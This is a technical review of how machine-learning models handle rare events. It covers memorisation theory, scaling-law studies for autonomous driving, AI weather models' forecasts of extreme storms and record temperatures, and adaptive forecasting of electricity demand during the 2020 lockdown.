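memorisation of an example = (chance of getting it right after training with it) − (chance of getting it right after training without it)

Feldman then calculates how much a model's error rate rises if it doesn't memorise. His example has 50,000 kinds of thing, with the kth most common having a probability proportional to 1/k, and n = 50,000 examples drawn from them. About 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error rate, because a kind seen once has an average frequency of about half of 1/n. By his figures, a model that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15% for a task with ten classes.

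Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the ImageNet photograph collection. For any training image, they could compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. For 1,298 test images, or about 2.6% of the test set, the result depended significantly on one training image. In most of these pairs, the two images looked alike.

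Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorisation directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra, randomly chosen label, which a network could predict only by remembering that image, and penalised the network for predicting it correctly. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on the full ImageNet collection but did not help on smaller portions of it. On a version with a long tail, the network could no longer identify the classes with few training images. This fits Feldman's account. It also explains why many engineers distrust memorisation, because where examples are plentiful, a network does better if it has to find what they have in common.

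If a fleet has recorded one oil patch, the argument implies that the model should store the scene and the driver's response. If the driver reacted badly, the model would store that too, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Judging by the pairs of similar photographs, this would help mostly in scenes that closely resemble the recording. If the fleet has never recorded a kind of event, the best any learner can do in Feldman's model is to give the most likely answer based on everything else it knows. On a dry road with oil on it, that could easily mean driving as if there were no oil.

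*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare things it has memorised separately. For example, a model that had memorised a hand-held stop sign and a flooded road might cope with a flagger standing in floodwater, though it would still need to have seen each part. The theory relies on a stylised setting, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls its extension to more typical datasets unclear.

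Feldman's measure of success also counts every mistake equally, so failing on an extremely rare event barely raises a model's average error. Average error is the wrong thing to minimise if the event kills someone.

### Recoveries missing from the logs

Driving adds a difficulty that photographs don't have, because a driving model's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a model trained by imitation steers slightly wrong and ends up half a metre from the centre of its lane. The human drivers in its training data were rarely there, so it has few examples of how to get back. Its next output is likely to be worse, which can take it further out. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) explains more generally that a skilled driver seldom comes close to breaking a rule of the road, so a model trained on that driver's logs never learns what coming close looks like.

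In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth, with no collisions among them. When trained by imitation alone, the model would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit it, although there was room to ease past.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a model could imitate well for the wrong reason. Its inputs included the vehicle's recent motion, and a human driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. A model can therefore learn to stop whenever the vehicle is slowing down, regardless of the sign. Such a model matches the recordings closely, but when it controls a vehicle, it never starts to slow down and so never stops. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples to make the model rely on other cues.

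The researchers created artificial examples of the missing recoveries. They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the vehicle by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers kept these paths and added separate penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the model would learn to avoid both. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one to reduce the risk that the model would learn to swerve. The resulting model drove a real car through turns and stop signs.

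Sixty days is a short log by present standards, but a longer log of equally careful driving would have much the same gap. A very large fleet of ordinary drivers would record some recoveries, since people do drift out of their lanes, but these recoveries would still be rare. Changing the data is much cheaper than waiting for more of them. *SimScale* (2025) moves the vehicle off its recorded path in simulation, renders what its cameras would have seen from there, and adds a suitable response. Responses from a planner that chose a new path generally worked better than ones that returned the vehicle to the human driver's final position.

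A model can sometimes recover from a driving error without having seen examples of recovery. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations by an automatic driver in the CARLA driving simulator. The model sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, even though nobody had added recoveries to its training data. However, it drove with no other traffic, and its training runs began from slightly varied positions, which may have taught it to make small corrections. The project lists an experiment to test whether the varied starts explain the recoveries as future work.

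Companies with vehicles on the road can also collect recoveries from the moments when a human takes over from the system. These recordings are valuable because they show real trouble that the model itself got into, but copying them is risky. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) explains that if a person takes over three seconds into a six-second path, the recording contains three seconds of the system's mistake followed by three seconds of human correction. A model that imitates the whole path may learn to make the mistake and then correct it late. The paper's method therefore generates alternative paths and scores them.

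### Fewer failures to learn from

As a driving system gets safer, it produces fewer failures for engineers to learn from. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year and fails once every 100,000 miles has 100 failures a year to study. If engineers make the system ten times safer, it has 10, and after another tenfold improvement it has one. The fleet would then have to drive a billion miles a year to produce 100 failures. Researchers who test commercial systems already have this problem, even in simulation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commercial planning software fails so much less often than standard driver models that finding its failures takes special search methods.

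In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng describe a "dilemma zone" in which a system is too unsafe for large-scale deployment but needs data from large-scale deployment to improve. Companies have since put robotaxis into public service, so systems can get past this zone in at least some cities, but each mile still yields fewer and fewer failures to learn from.

Liu and Feng suggest recording human drivers instead. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year and have about six million crashes, so cameras in cars could record many of these events. But people and software tend to fail in different situations, and a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone shows little about what causes a perception model to fail. Tesla addresses this with shadow mode, which runs the driving software in the background while a person drives and saves the moments when the software would have acted differently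 from the driver. This finds situations that are difficult for the software without putting it in control, but it misses those where the driver and the software make the same mistake.

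## Experiments that give driving models more data

Engineers can test whether more driving data helps by training the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and measuring its error each time. The results often lie close to a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law and extend to predict what still more data would achieve. The usual curve is a power law:

error = constant × (amount of data)^(−b)

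The error falls faster when b is larger. Halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data, so each halving takes far more data than the one before.

Most scaling studies use open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and researchers measure how far it lies from the path the human driver took. In closed-loop tests, the model drives a simulated vehicle, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. More data clearly lowers average open-loop error, but the evidence on closed-loop driving is mixed, and there is little evidence on rare events.

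### Average error

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on six datasets. The smallest had 10,000 short recordings of human driving, and the largest had 4 million, or about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the model's path and the driver's followed a power law with b = 0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. Starting from 30,000 hours, the first halving would take 1.2 million hours, which a large fleet could record, and the second would take 48 million hours.

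Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used datasets that doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192. The curve that fitted their results best levels off:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^(−0.396)

The error here is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds, scaled so that the largest error, from the model with the least data, is 1. The formula gives an error of 0.58 at 8,192 hours and can never go below 0.543, so no amount of data would halve the error. Naumann and colleagues estimate that even a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours, about 33 times what they had.

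According to Zheng's curve, 40 times as much data would halve the error, while according to Naumann's it would lower the error by about 5%. Neither forecast is very reliable. Zheng and colleagues fitted only six points, using a plain power law, which cannot level off. Naumann and colleagues used a deliberately simple model that processed one camera image at a time. With an image-processing network about twice the size, the model needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192, so the smaller model had been limiting the gains from more data. But their forecasts also tended to underestimate how much data was needed. A curve fitted to results up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an error that actually took 8,192.

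Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, drawn from 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. They plotted error against computing power instead of miles, and increased the size of the model and the dataset together. With ten times the computing power, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times larger trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

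Here too, a power law fitted better with a constant added. Some of that constant may be a real limit, because nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do in the next 11 seconds. Baniodeh and colleagues think much of it could instead come from the limited size of the dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

The largest of these studies used a dataset covering 5.6 million miles. An event that happens once per 100 million miles had only about a 5% chance of appearing in it, so even this study provides almost no evidence about events that rare.

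### Closed-loop driving

Baniodeh and colleagues then gave each model a route and had it drive through 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. They counted a scene as a failure if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute grew. This is probably the best evidence for scale, because the models had to drive, and had to do so in varied and interesting scenes.

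Waymo's blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), says the result suggests that more data and computing power can improve real-world driving. That may be right, but all the tests were in simulation. The failure count also combines collisions with hesitation, so it does not show how far collisions fell. The models received a prepared list of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images, so the study could not show whether more data helps a vehicle recognise a flooded road.

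The other closed-loop results are less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, where the main task was staying in lane. The average distance driven before the vehicle left the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about a kilometre, although open-loop error kept falling. A larger planning network did not help. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites this study for steady gains in closed-loop driving, but Naumann and colleagues report a plateau. Zheng and colleagues scored their models in 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for efficiency and for following the route kept rising with more data, while scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

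Part of the disagreement may come from the simulators. Naumann's models trained on real camera images but then had to drive using rendered ones, whereas Waymo's received the same kind of simplified scene in training and testing. Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to resemble the simulator's, without success, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They attribute part of the plateau to the shortage of recoveries in human driving logs.

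Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined what extra data changed inside the models. They trained one group of models to imitate human drivers, on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Closed-loop results improved with more scenes but began to level off after about 20,000. The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to look for predictions of where surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter, but they still did not reliably pick out the most dangerous ones. In near-collisions, the correct prediction about the other vehicle often appeared too late to be useful. When the researchers inserted the correct prediction into the network,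 the planned path usually became safer.

Jeon and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards in a simulator. Trained on at most 10,000 scenes, these models had far fewer collisions than the imitation models trained on many more scenes. Simulator training may therefore improve safety more than extra recordings do, though these models were also late to predict the other vehicle's movement in near-collisions. The simulator had no traffic lights or overpasses, so the task was easier than city driving.

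### Adding examples of one situation

Average error mostly reflects ordinary driving. In Naumann's data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turning and 3% was changing lanes. With all 8,192 hours of training data, the model's error after three seconds was 0.88 metres when keeping its lane and 1.73 metres in turns, even though turns are not rare in everyday driving.

Zheng and colleagues changed the mix of data while keeping the total amount the same. They sorted 2 million recordings into 23 types and picked two on which the model did badly, both involving side roads. They added recordings of those types and removed others. Doubling the number of examples of these types cut the error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it cut the error by 22.8% to 32.9%.

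These gains are close to what their power law predicts for the whole dataset, where doubling all the data would lower the average error by about 12% and quadrupling it by about 23%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the error in a situation depends mostly on how many examples of that situation the model has seen. More ordinary driving does help with rare types because it includes a few more examples of them, but it is a very expensive way to get them. If a type has 1,000 examples among 2 million recordings and its error follows the same curve, halving that error would take 40,000 examples. A company could record or stage the missing 39,000, or it could expand the whole dataset to 80 million recordings.

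The experiment covered two types, each of which started with hundreds or thousands of examples. It does not show that the curve holds for an event with three examples, and the curve cannot hold for an event with none.

Researchers can also change the mix by generating the missing scenes. *FPD-Drive* (2026) combines about 106,000 scenes from a public benchmark with 134,000 from SimScale's simulations, and its larger version adds 158,800 scenes made by a video generator. Nearly all the video generator's scenes show left or right turns. People specify where the objects go and the generator produces matching camera images, so here too someone must think of a hazard before it can be included.

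### A benchmark of rare scenes

Waymo built *WOD-E2E* to measure how well models handle rare events. It used software to search its driving logs for situations such as a uniformed person directing traffic, a cyclist losing control, or an animal on the road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the software selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is the 0.03% mentioned earlier. The finished dataset has 4,021 clips, of which 2,037 are for training.

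The 0.03% figure is about one mile in 3,000, so these scenes are rare compared with ordinary driving but far more common than serious crashes. The figure also depends on the search, because the rules relied on automatic labels for the objects and lanes in each log, and reviewers saw only the clips the software had picked. If the labelling software missed an unusual hazard, the clip could easily have been among the discarded 99.9%.

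The benchmark is an open-loop test. For each scene, human raters choose three possible paths for the vehicle and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a serious fault, such as a collision or an illegal move, and 1 for a minor one, such as needless braking, and can deduct more if several faults occur together. A model's path gets the score of the rated path it matches best. At normal speeds, a match must be within about 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside those limits the score drops steeply, but never below 4.

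Among the 2025 entries that the paper describes, a model called Poutine had the highest average score, 7.99. The other five scored between 7.54 and 7.78. These averages are hard to interpret as measures of safety. A model that scored 9 in 80% of scenes and went badly wrong in the other 20%, earning the minimum score of 4, would average 8, slightly more than Poutine.

The usual measure, average distance from the human driver's path, is a poor substitute because it was only loosely related to the raters' scores across 19 entries. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but scored well below most of the others, while HMVLM had a larger distance than many and scored near the top. One reason is that a rare scene often has several good responses. If a scooter falls into the road, the vehicle might brake or steer around it, and a model that brakes will be far from the recorded path if the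 driver steered. A path can also average only half a metre from the recorded one and still hit the scooter. Scaling curves for open-loop error are therefore a weak measure of danger, even when researchers compute them on rare scenes only.

Waymo also used the benchmark to test whether training on rare scenes helps. The baseline model scored 7.14 on an internal set of long-tail scenes. Further training on a couple of thousand rare clips from the benchmark raised the score to 7.22. Giving the model more cameras then raised it by about the same amount, to 7.30, and letting it generate several answers raised it to 7.39.

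### Random and rare data compared in simulation

The most direct comparison comes from *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for using the unusual events that dashcams record. Most driving models need views from several cameras, but a dashcam usually has only the front one. OpenLongTail estimates how the vehicle moved, then uses a video generator to add synthetic side and rear views to the real footage.

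Liu and colleagues started with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that combines camera images with language-based reasoning to plan a path. They trained one version further on 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings, and others on those recordings plus rare events from NVIDIA's dataset, with either real or generated side views. Two more versions were also trained on rare scenes from WOD-E2E. Each version then drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and generates new camera images as the vehicle moves. The table gives the share of events that ended in a collision.

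| Further training | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Random + NVIDIA rare events, real views | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random + NVIDIA rare events, generated views | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random + NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, real views | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
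| Random + NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, generated views | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |

These percentages come from a very small sample. Liu and colleagues report 53 test events, with two runs of each, but the figures in the table fit a set of only 18 (17 for the untrained model): eight complex intersections, two events with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two work zones. On that reading, the model trained on random data collided in two of 18 events, and the models trained with NVIDIA's rare events collided in none. If the random-data model and one of the rare-event models were equally safe and had two collisions between them, both would be the random-data model's about one time in four. A model with a true collision rate of 15% would get through 18 events without a collision about one time in 20.

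Collisions fell from about ten in 17 with no further training to two in 18 after training on the 10,000 random recordings, the only difference too large to put down to chance. Some of this strikingly large gain from ordinary data may come from the model adapting to the test's set-up, as Liu and colleagues imply by labelling the version trained on random recordings an adaptation baseline.

The design also doesn't show whether the rare events helped because they were rare. Liu and colleagues added them to the random recordings, so the models trained on them had more data in total. A fairer comparison would be with models given the same number of extra random recordings.

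Adding Waymo's rare scenes seems to have made driving at complex intersections slightly worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in content, since the test included intersections where cones or a police officer overrode the usual lanes. NVIDIA's data had 671 examples of cones or closures changing the route and 62 of people directing traffic, while Waymo's had 52 and none. The explanation is plausible, and the driving score for these intersections also fell by about 0.05 with both real and generated views, but the increase in collisions was a single event. If the explanation is correct, "rare data" is too broad a category to be useful, because training on one kind of rare scene does little to improve driving in another.

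WOD-E2E and the AlpaSim scenes contain only events that a vehicle recorded and that people or software then recognised as unusual, a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. A model could score perfectly on both and still fail in a situation that no fleet has encountered, and neither test can estimate how much of the risk comes from such situations. In OpenLongTail, the extra training data and the test cover similar kinds of event, so the experiment mainly shows whether engineers can fix a weakness they already know about.

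### Can general knowledge replace rare examples?

Zheng and colleagues report some evidence that, as their datasets grew, models began to handle new scenes and manoeuvres by combining what they had learned. Better generalisation of this kind could greatly reduce the risk from unseen events.

A robotaxi's recordings may hold more useful data than its mileage reflects, because they capture the behaviour of everyone around it as well as its own. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users and found that the models could still predict how Waymo's vehicle would move. Ten miles of observing others were about as useful as two or three miles of the vehicle's own recorded driving. Other road users make more mistakes than Waymo's safety drivers, so watching them might supply some of the near-misses that careful driving lacks, although the study did not test this. *DriveVLA-W0* tries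 to get more from each recording by training the model to predict what it will see next as well as what the driver did, and argues that this makes extra data more valuable.

Driving models can also get general knowledge from the internet. A model trained on billions of web pages and photographs has learned from examples of floods, horses and police officers before it is trained on any driving logs. Waymo's baseline for WOD-E2E started from Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. Its only driving data was the benchmark's 2,037 training clips, about 11 hours in total. It scored only a little below 7.54 despite so little driving data, but the entry that scored 7.54 was a small network with no language model.

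The rest of the leaderboard is just as hard to interpret. Poutine, the winner, builds on a language model and generates reasoning in words before it outputs a path. Two other entries that work this way scored 7.56 and 7.74, below UniPlan, which scored 7.78 without a language model. Poutine also used the raters' score as its reward during reinforcement learning, so part of its lead probably comes from training for this test. Waymo's researchers conclude that extra driving datasets help language-based models more than others, perhaps because such models can reason about what the datasets have in common. Yet HMVLM, which trained on WOD-E2E alone, beat AutoVLA, which had two additional datasets. The entries differ in too many other ways for the ranking to show whether extra datasets help language-based models more.

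Alpamayo is a better test of reasoning because it had to drive. Before further training, R1 collided in more than half of the long-tail events, and version 1.5 did no better, colliding in 61%. After training on 10,000 ordinary recordings, none chosen for rarity, R1 avoided a collision in about 16 of 18 events. This fits the view that a model with broad knowledge needs only modest further training to cope with unfamiliar scenes. However, Liu and colleagues did not train a model without language-based reasoning on the same data and test it on the same events, so their results don't show that reasoning caused the improvement.

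## Tests in weather forecasting and other changing systems

In weather forecasting, as in driving, machine-learned models do well on average, while the rarest events do the most harm. But weather is far easier to study. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Because ERA5 covers the whole planet, researchers can find the extremes in it, delete them and retrain a model. Nobody can do this as cleanly with a fleet's logs, where most rare events never appeared. Forecasters can also compare these models with physics-based ones, which calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. Those equations apply to a record-breaking storm as much as to an ordinary one.

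### Removing the strongest storms from training

A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially. They deleted from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 every global weather snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale. They then trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on this reduced set and on four others for comparison.

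| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong storms kept | About the same |
| The quarter with strong tropical cyclones | Failed to reach Category 5 |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

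The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, which Sun and colleagues treated as Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. For each training set, the researchers made 255 forecasts of Lee by running five separately trained copies of the model from 51 slightly different starting conditions. With strong storms in the training data, almost all the forecasts fell below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Without them, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days. A forecaster relying on that model would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

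Starting the forecast later, when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, did not help. The model received accurate, current data about the storm but still wrongly forecast that it would weaken, because its training data contained no examples of how such storms develop.

The randomly reduced training set is most relevant to the value of extra miles. Removing a quarter of the data at random had little effect on forecasts of the strongest storms, but removing the quarter that contained strong storms ruined them. Standard accuracy scores did not reveal this damage, because the model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

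It also predicted cyclone paths about as well as the full model did. Paths are easier to predict because large-scale winds steer the storms, and those winds are not rare. AI models can still have trouble with unusual paths. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models in 2020–2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

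The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics, since heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms from just one ocean still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the one trained on everything.

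Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet. They speculate that other AI weather models would fail in the same way because those models learn similarly. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the model failed because it had not learned a basic physical balance between wind and pressure. When its training data included strong storms, FourCastNet still got that balance wrong near the centre of a storm, but it forecast Category 5 storms fairly well.

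### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, kept the training data unchanged and looked for later events outside its range. For each small area of land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for thousands of these because neighbouring areas count separately.

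The main test compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models mostly did better across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths. The gap was largest in the shortest forecasts.

The AI models forecast record heat, cold and wind as less extreme than they were, and predicted too few records. In forecasts made two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records by much less than the AI models did. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares the AI models' behaviour to an "implicit ceiling" near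 the most extreme values in the training data.

Two papers dispute this interpretation: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). The AI models in Zhang's study each give a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. If days are selected because they turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of that average will be too low for them.

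A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a day's temperature differs from normal by a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both following a bell curve, with variances P and U. Among days with the same final temperature, a perfect forecast of the average falls short by

average shortfall = (departure from normal) × U / (P + U)

If the predictable part has a standard deviation of 4 degrees and the unpredictable part has one of 2 degrees, U / (P + U) is 4 / (16 + 4), or one fifth. The perfect forecast is then 2 degrees too low on average on days 10 degrees above normal, and 3 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above normal. The error grows linearly even though there is no ceiling, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found does not by itself prove that one exists.

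But this argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics model, so it represents one possible outcome instead of an average. If its random part is unrelated to what the atmosphere later did, it will still fall short on the selected days by the same amount on average.

One possible explanation is the data used to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own starting conditions, which is standard practice. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature depended on this choice. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when all the forecasts were scored against ERA5, but larger errors when they were scored against HRES's starting conditions. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either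 dataset. The evidence against these AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

A ceiling, if there is one, also seems to vary between models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that the error of AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, barely grew with the severity of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. All the models it examined had much more trouble with cold extremes. Differences between the models followed their training methods more closely than their architecture.

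### Forecasts that give probabilities

The three models that Zhang and colleagues compared are also an "older generation", according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer AI models produce an ensemble of several dozen possible outcomes, and the share that breaks a record is the forecast probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these newer models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data.

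Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with those from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics ensemble and WeatherGen 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction of the physics ensemble reduced its share to 9–16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

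The results also depend on the choice of reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The results above use the operational data. Against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble did better at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of their ensembles.

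Wessel and colleagues counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may already have included some temperatures that high in the same places. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records against the 1979–2021 period. With ERA5 as the reference, all four AI ensembles they tested still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at every forecast length from two to ten days. Three of the four also did better on wind records.

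In two-day heat forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a system can predict the records that do happen. Only 28 cases exceeded the old heat record by more than two standard deviations of the area's yearly maximum for that month. On those, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble's. However, scoring only the cases where extreme heat occurred favours a system that predicts too many extremes, and the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. With only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave, it isn't clear which system is better. On the 203 cases of equally extreme record cold, WeatherNext 2's error was about half the physics ensemble's.

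The newer models have also improved at forecasting cyclones, but mainly their location. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so training on more years of it would repeat the error. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones instead added a database of cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the resulting model forecasts intensity better than specialised regional physics models do. The system has run live since June 2025.

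These results show that AI models can predict some local records better than physics-based models, but they do not overturn the finding of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data already has examples of it. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues think this was because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this kind of transfer. Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical cyclones in every region from the training data, so their model had no examples of them from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they point to removal experiments as a way to investigate those limits.

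### Electricity demand during a lockdown

The weather models in these tests did not keep learning during extreme events. Electricity demand in 2020 shows what happens when a model can, because demand changed suddenly in the first COVID-19 lockdowns and stayed different for months.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) started from the kind of model that the French electricity company EDF uses. The model adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. They fitted it to data from 2012 to August 2019 and then tested several ways of updating it.

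One was a Kalman filter, a rule that corrects an estimate with each new observation. Here the estimates are coefficients that make each effect in the model stronger or weaker:

new coefficient = old coefficient + gain × (actual demand − predicted demand)

The gain determines how far one prediction error moves the coefficient. It is large when the filter assigns high uncertainty to its current estimate, and small when it attributes most prediction errors to random noise. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

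| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on past years | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, coefficients assumed constant | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, gradual change allowed | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, gradual change and a sudden break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fixed model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |

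The filter that assumed constant coefficients hardly helped in the first month, even though it received every new observation. It gave each past day equal weight, so a few weeks of lockdown had little effect compared with years of normal demand. The best filter nearly halved the error, but people had to supply the date of the break. Obst and colleagues increased the uncertainty of the filter's coefficients on that date so that it would adapt quickly to the next few days. The date was easy to supply because the government had announced the lockdown. They also ran the test in hindsight and used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat larger.

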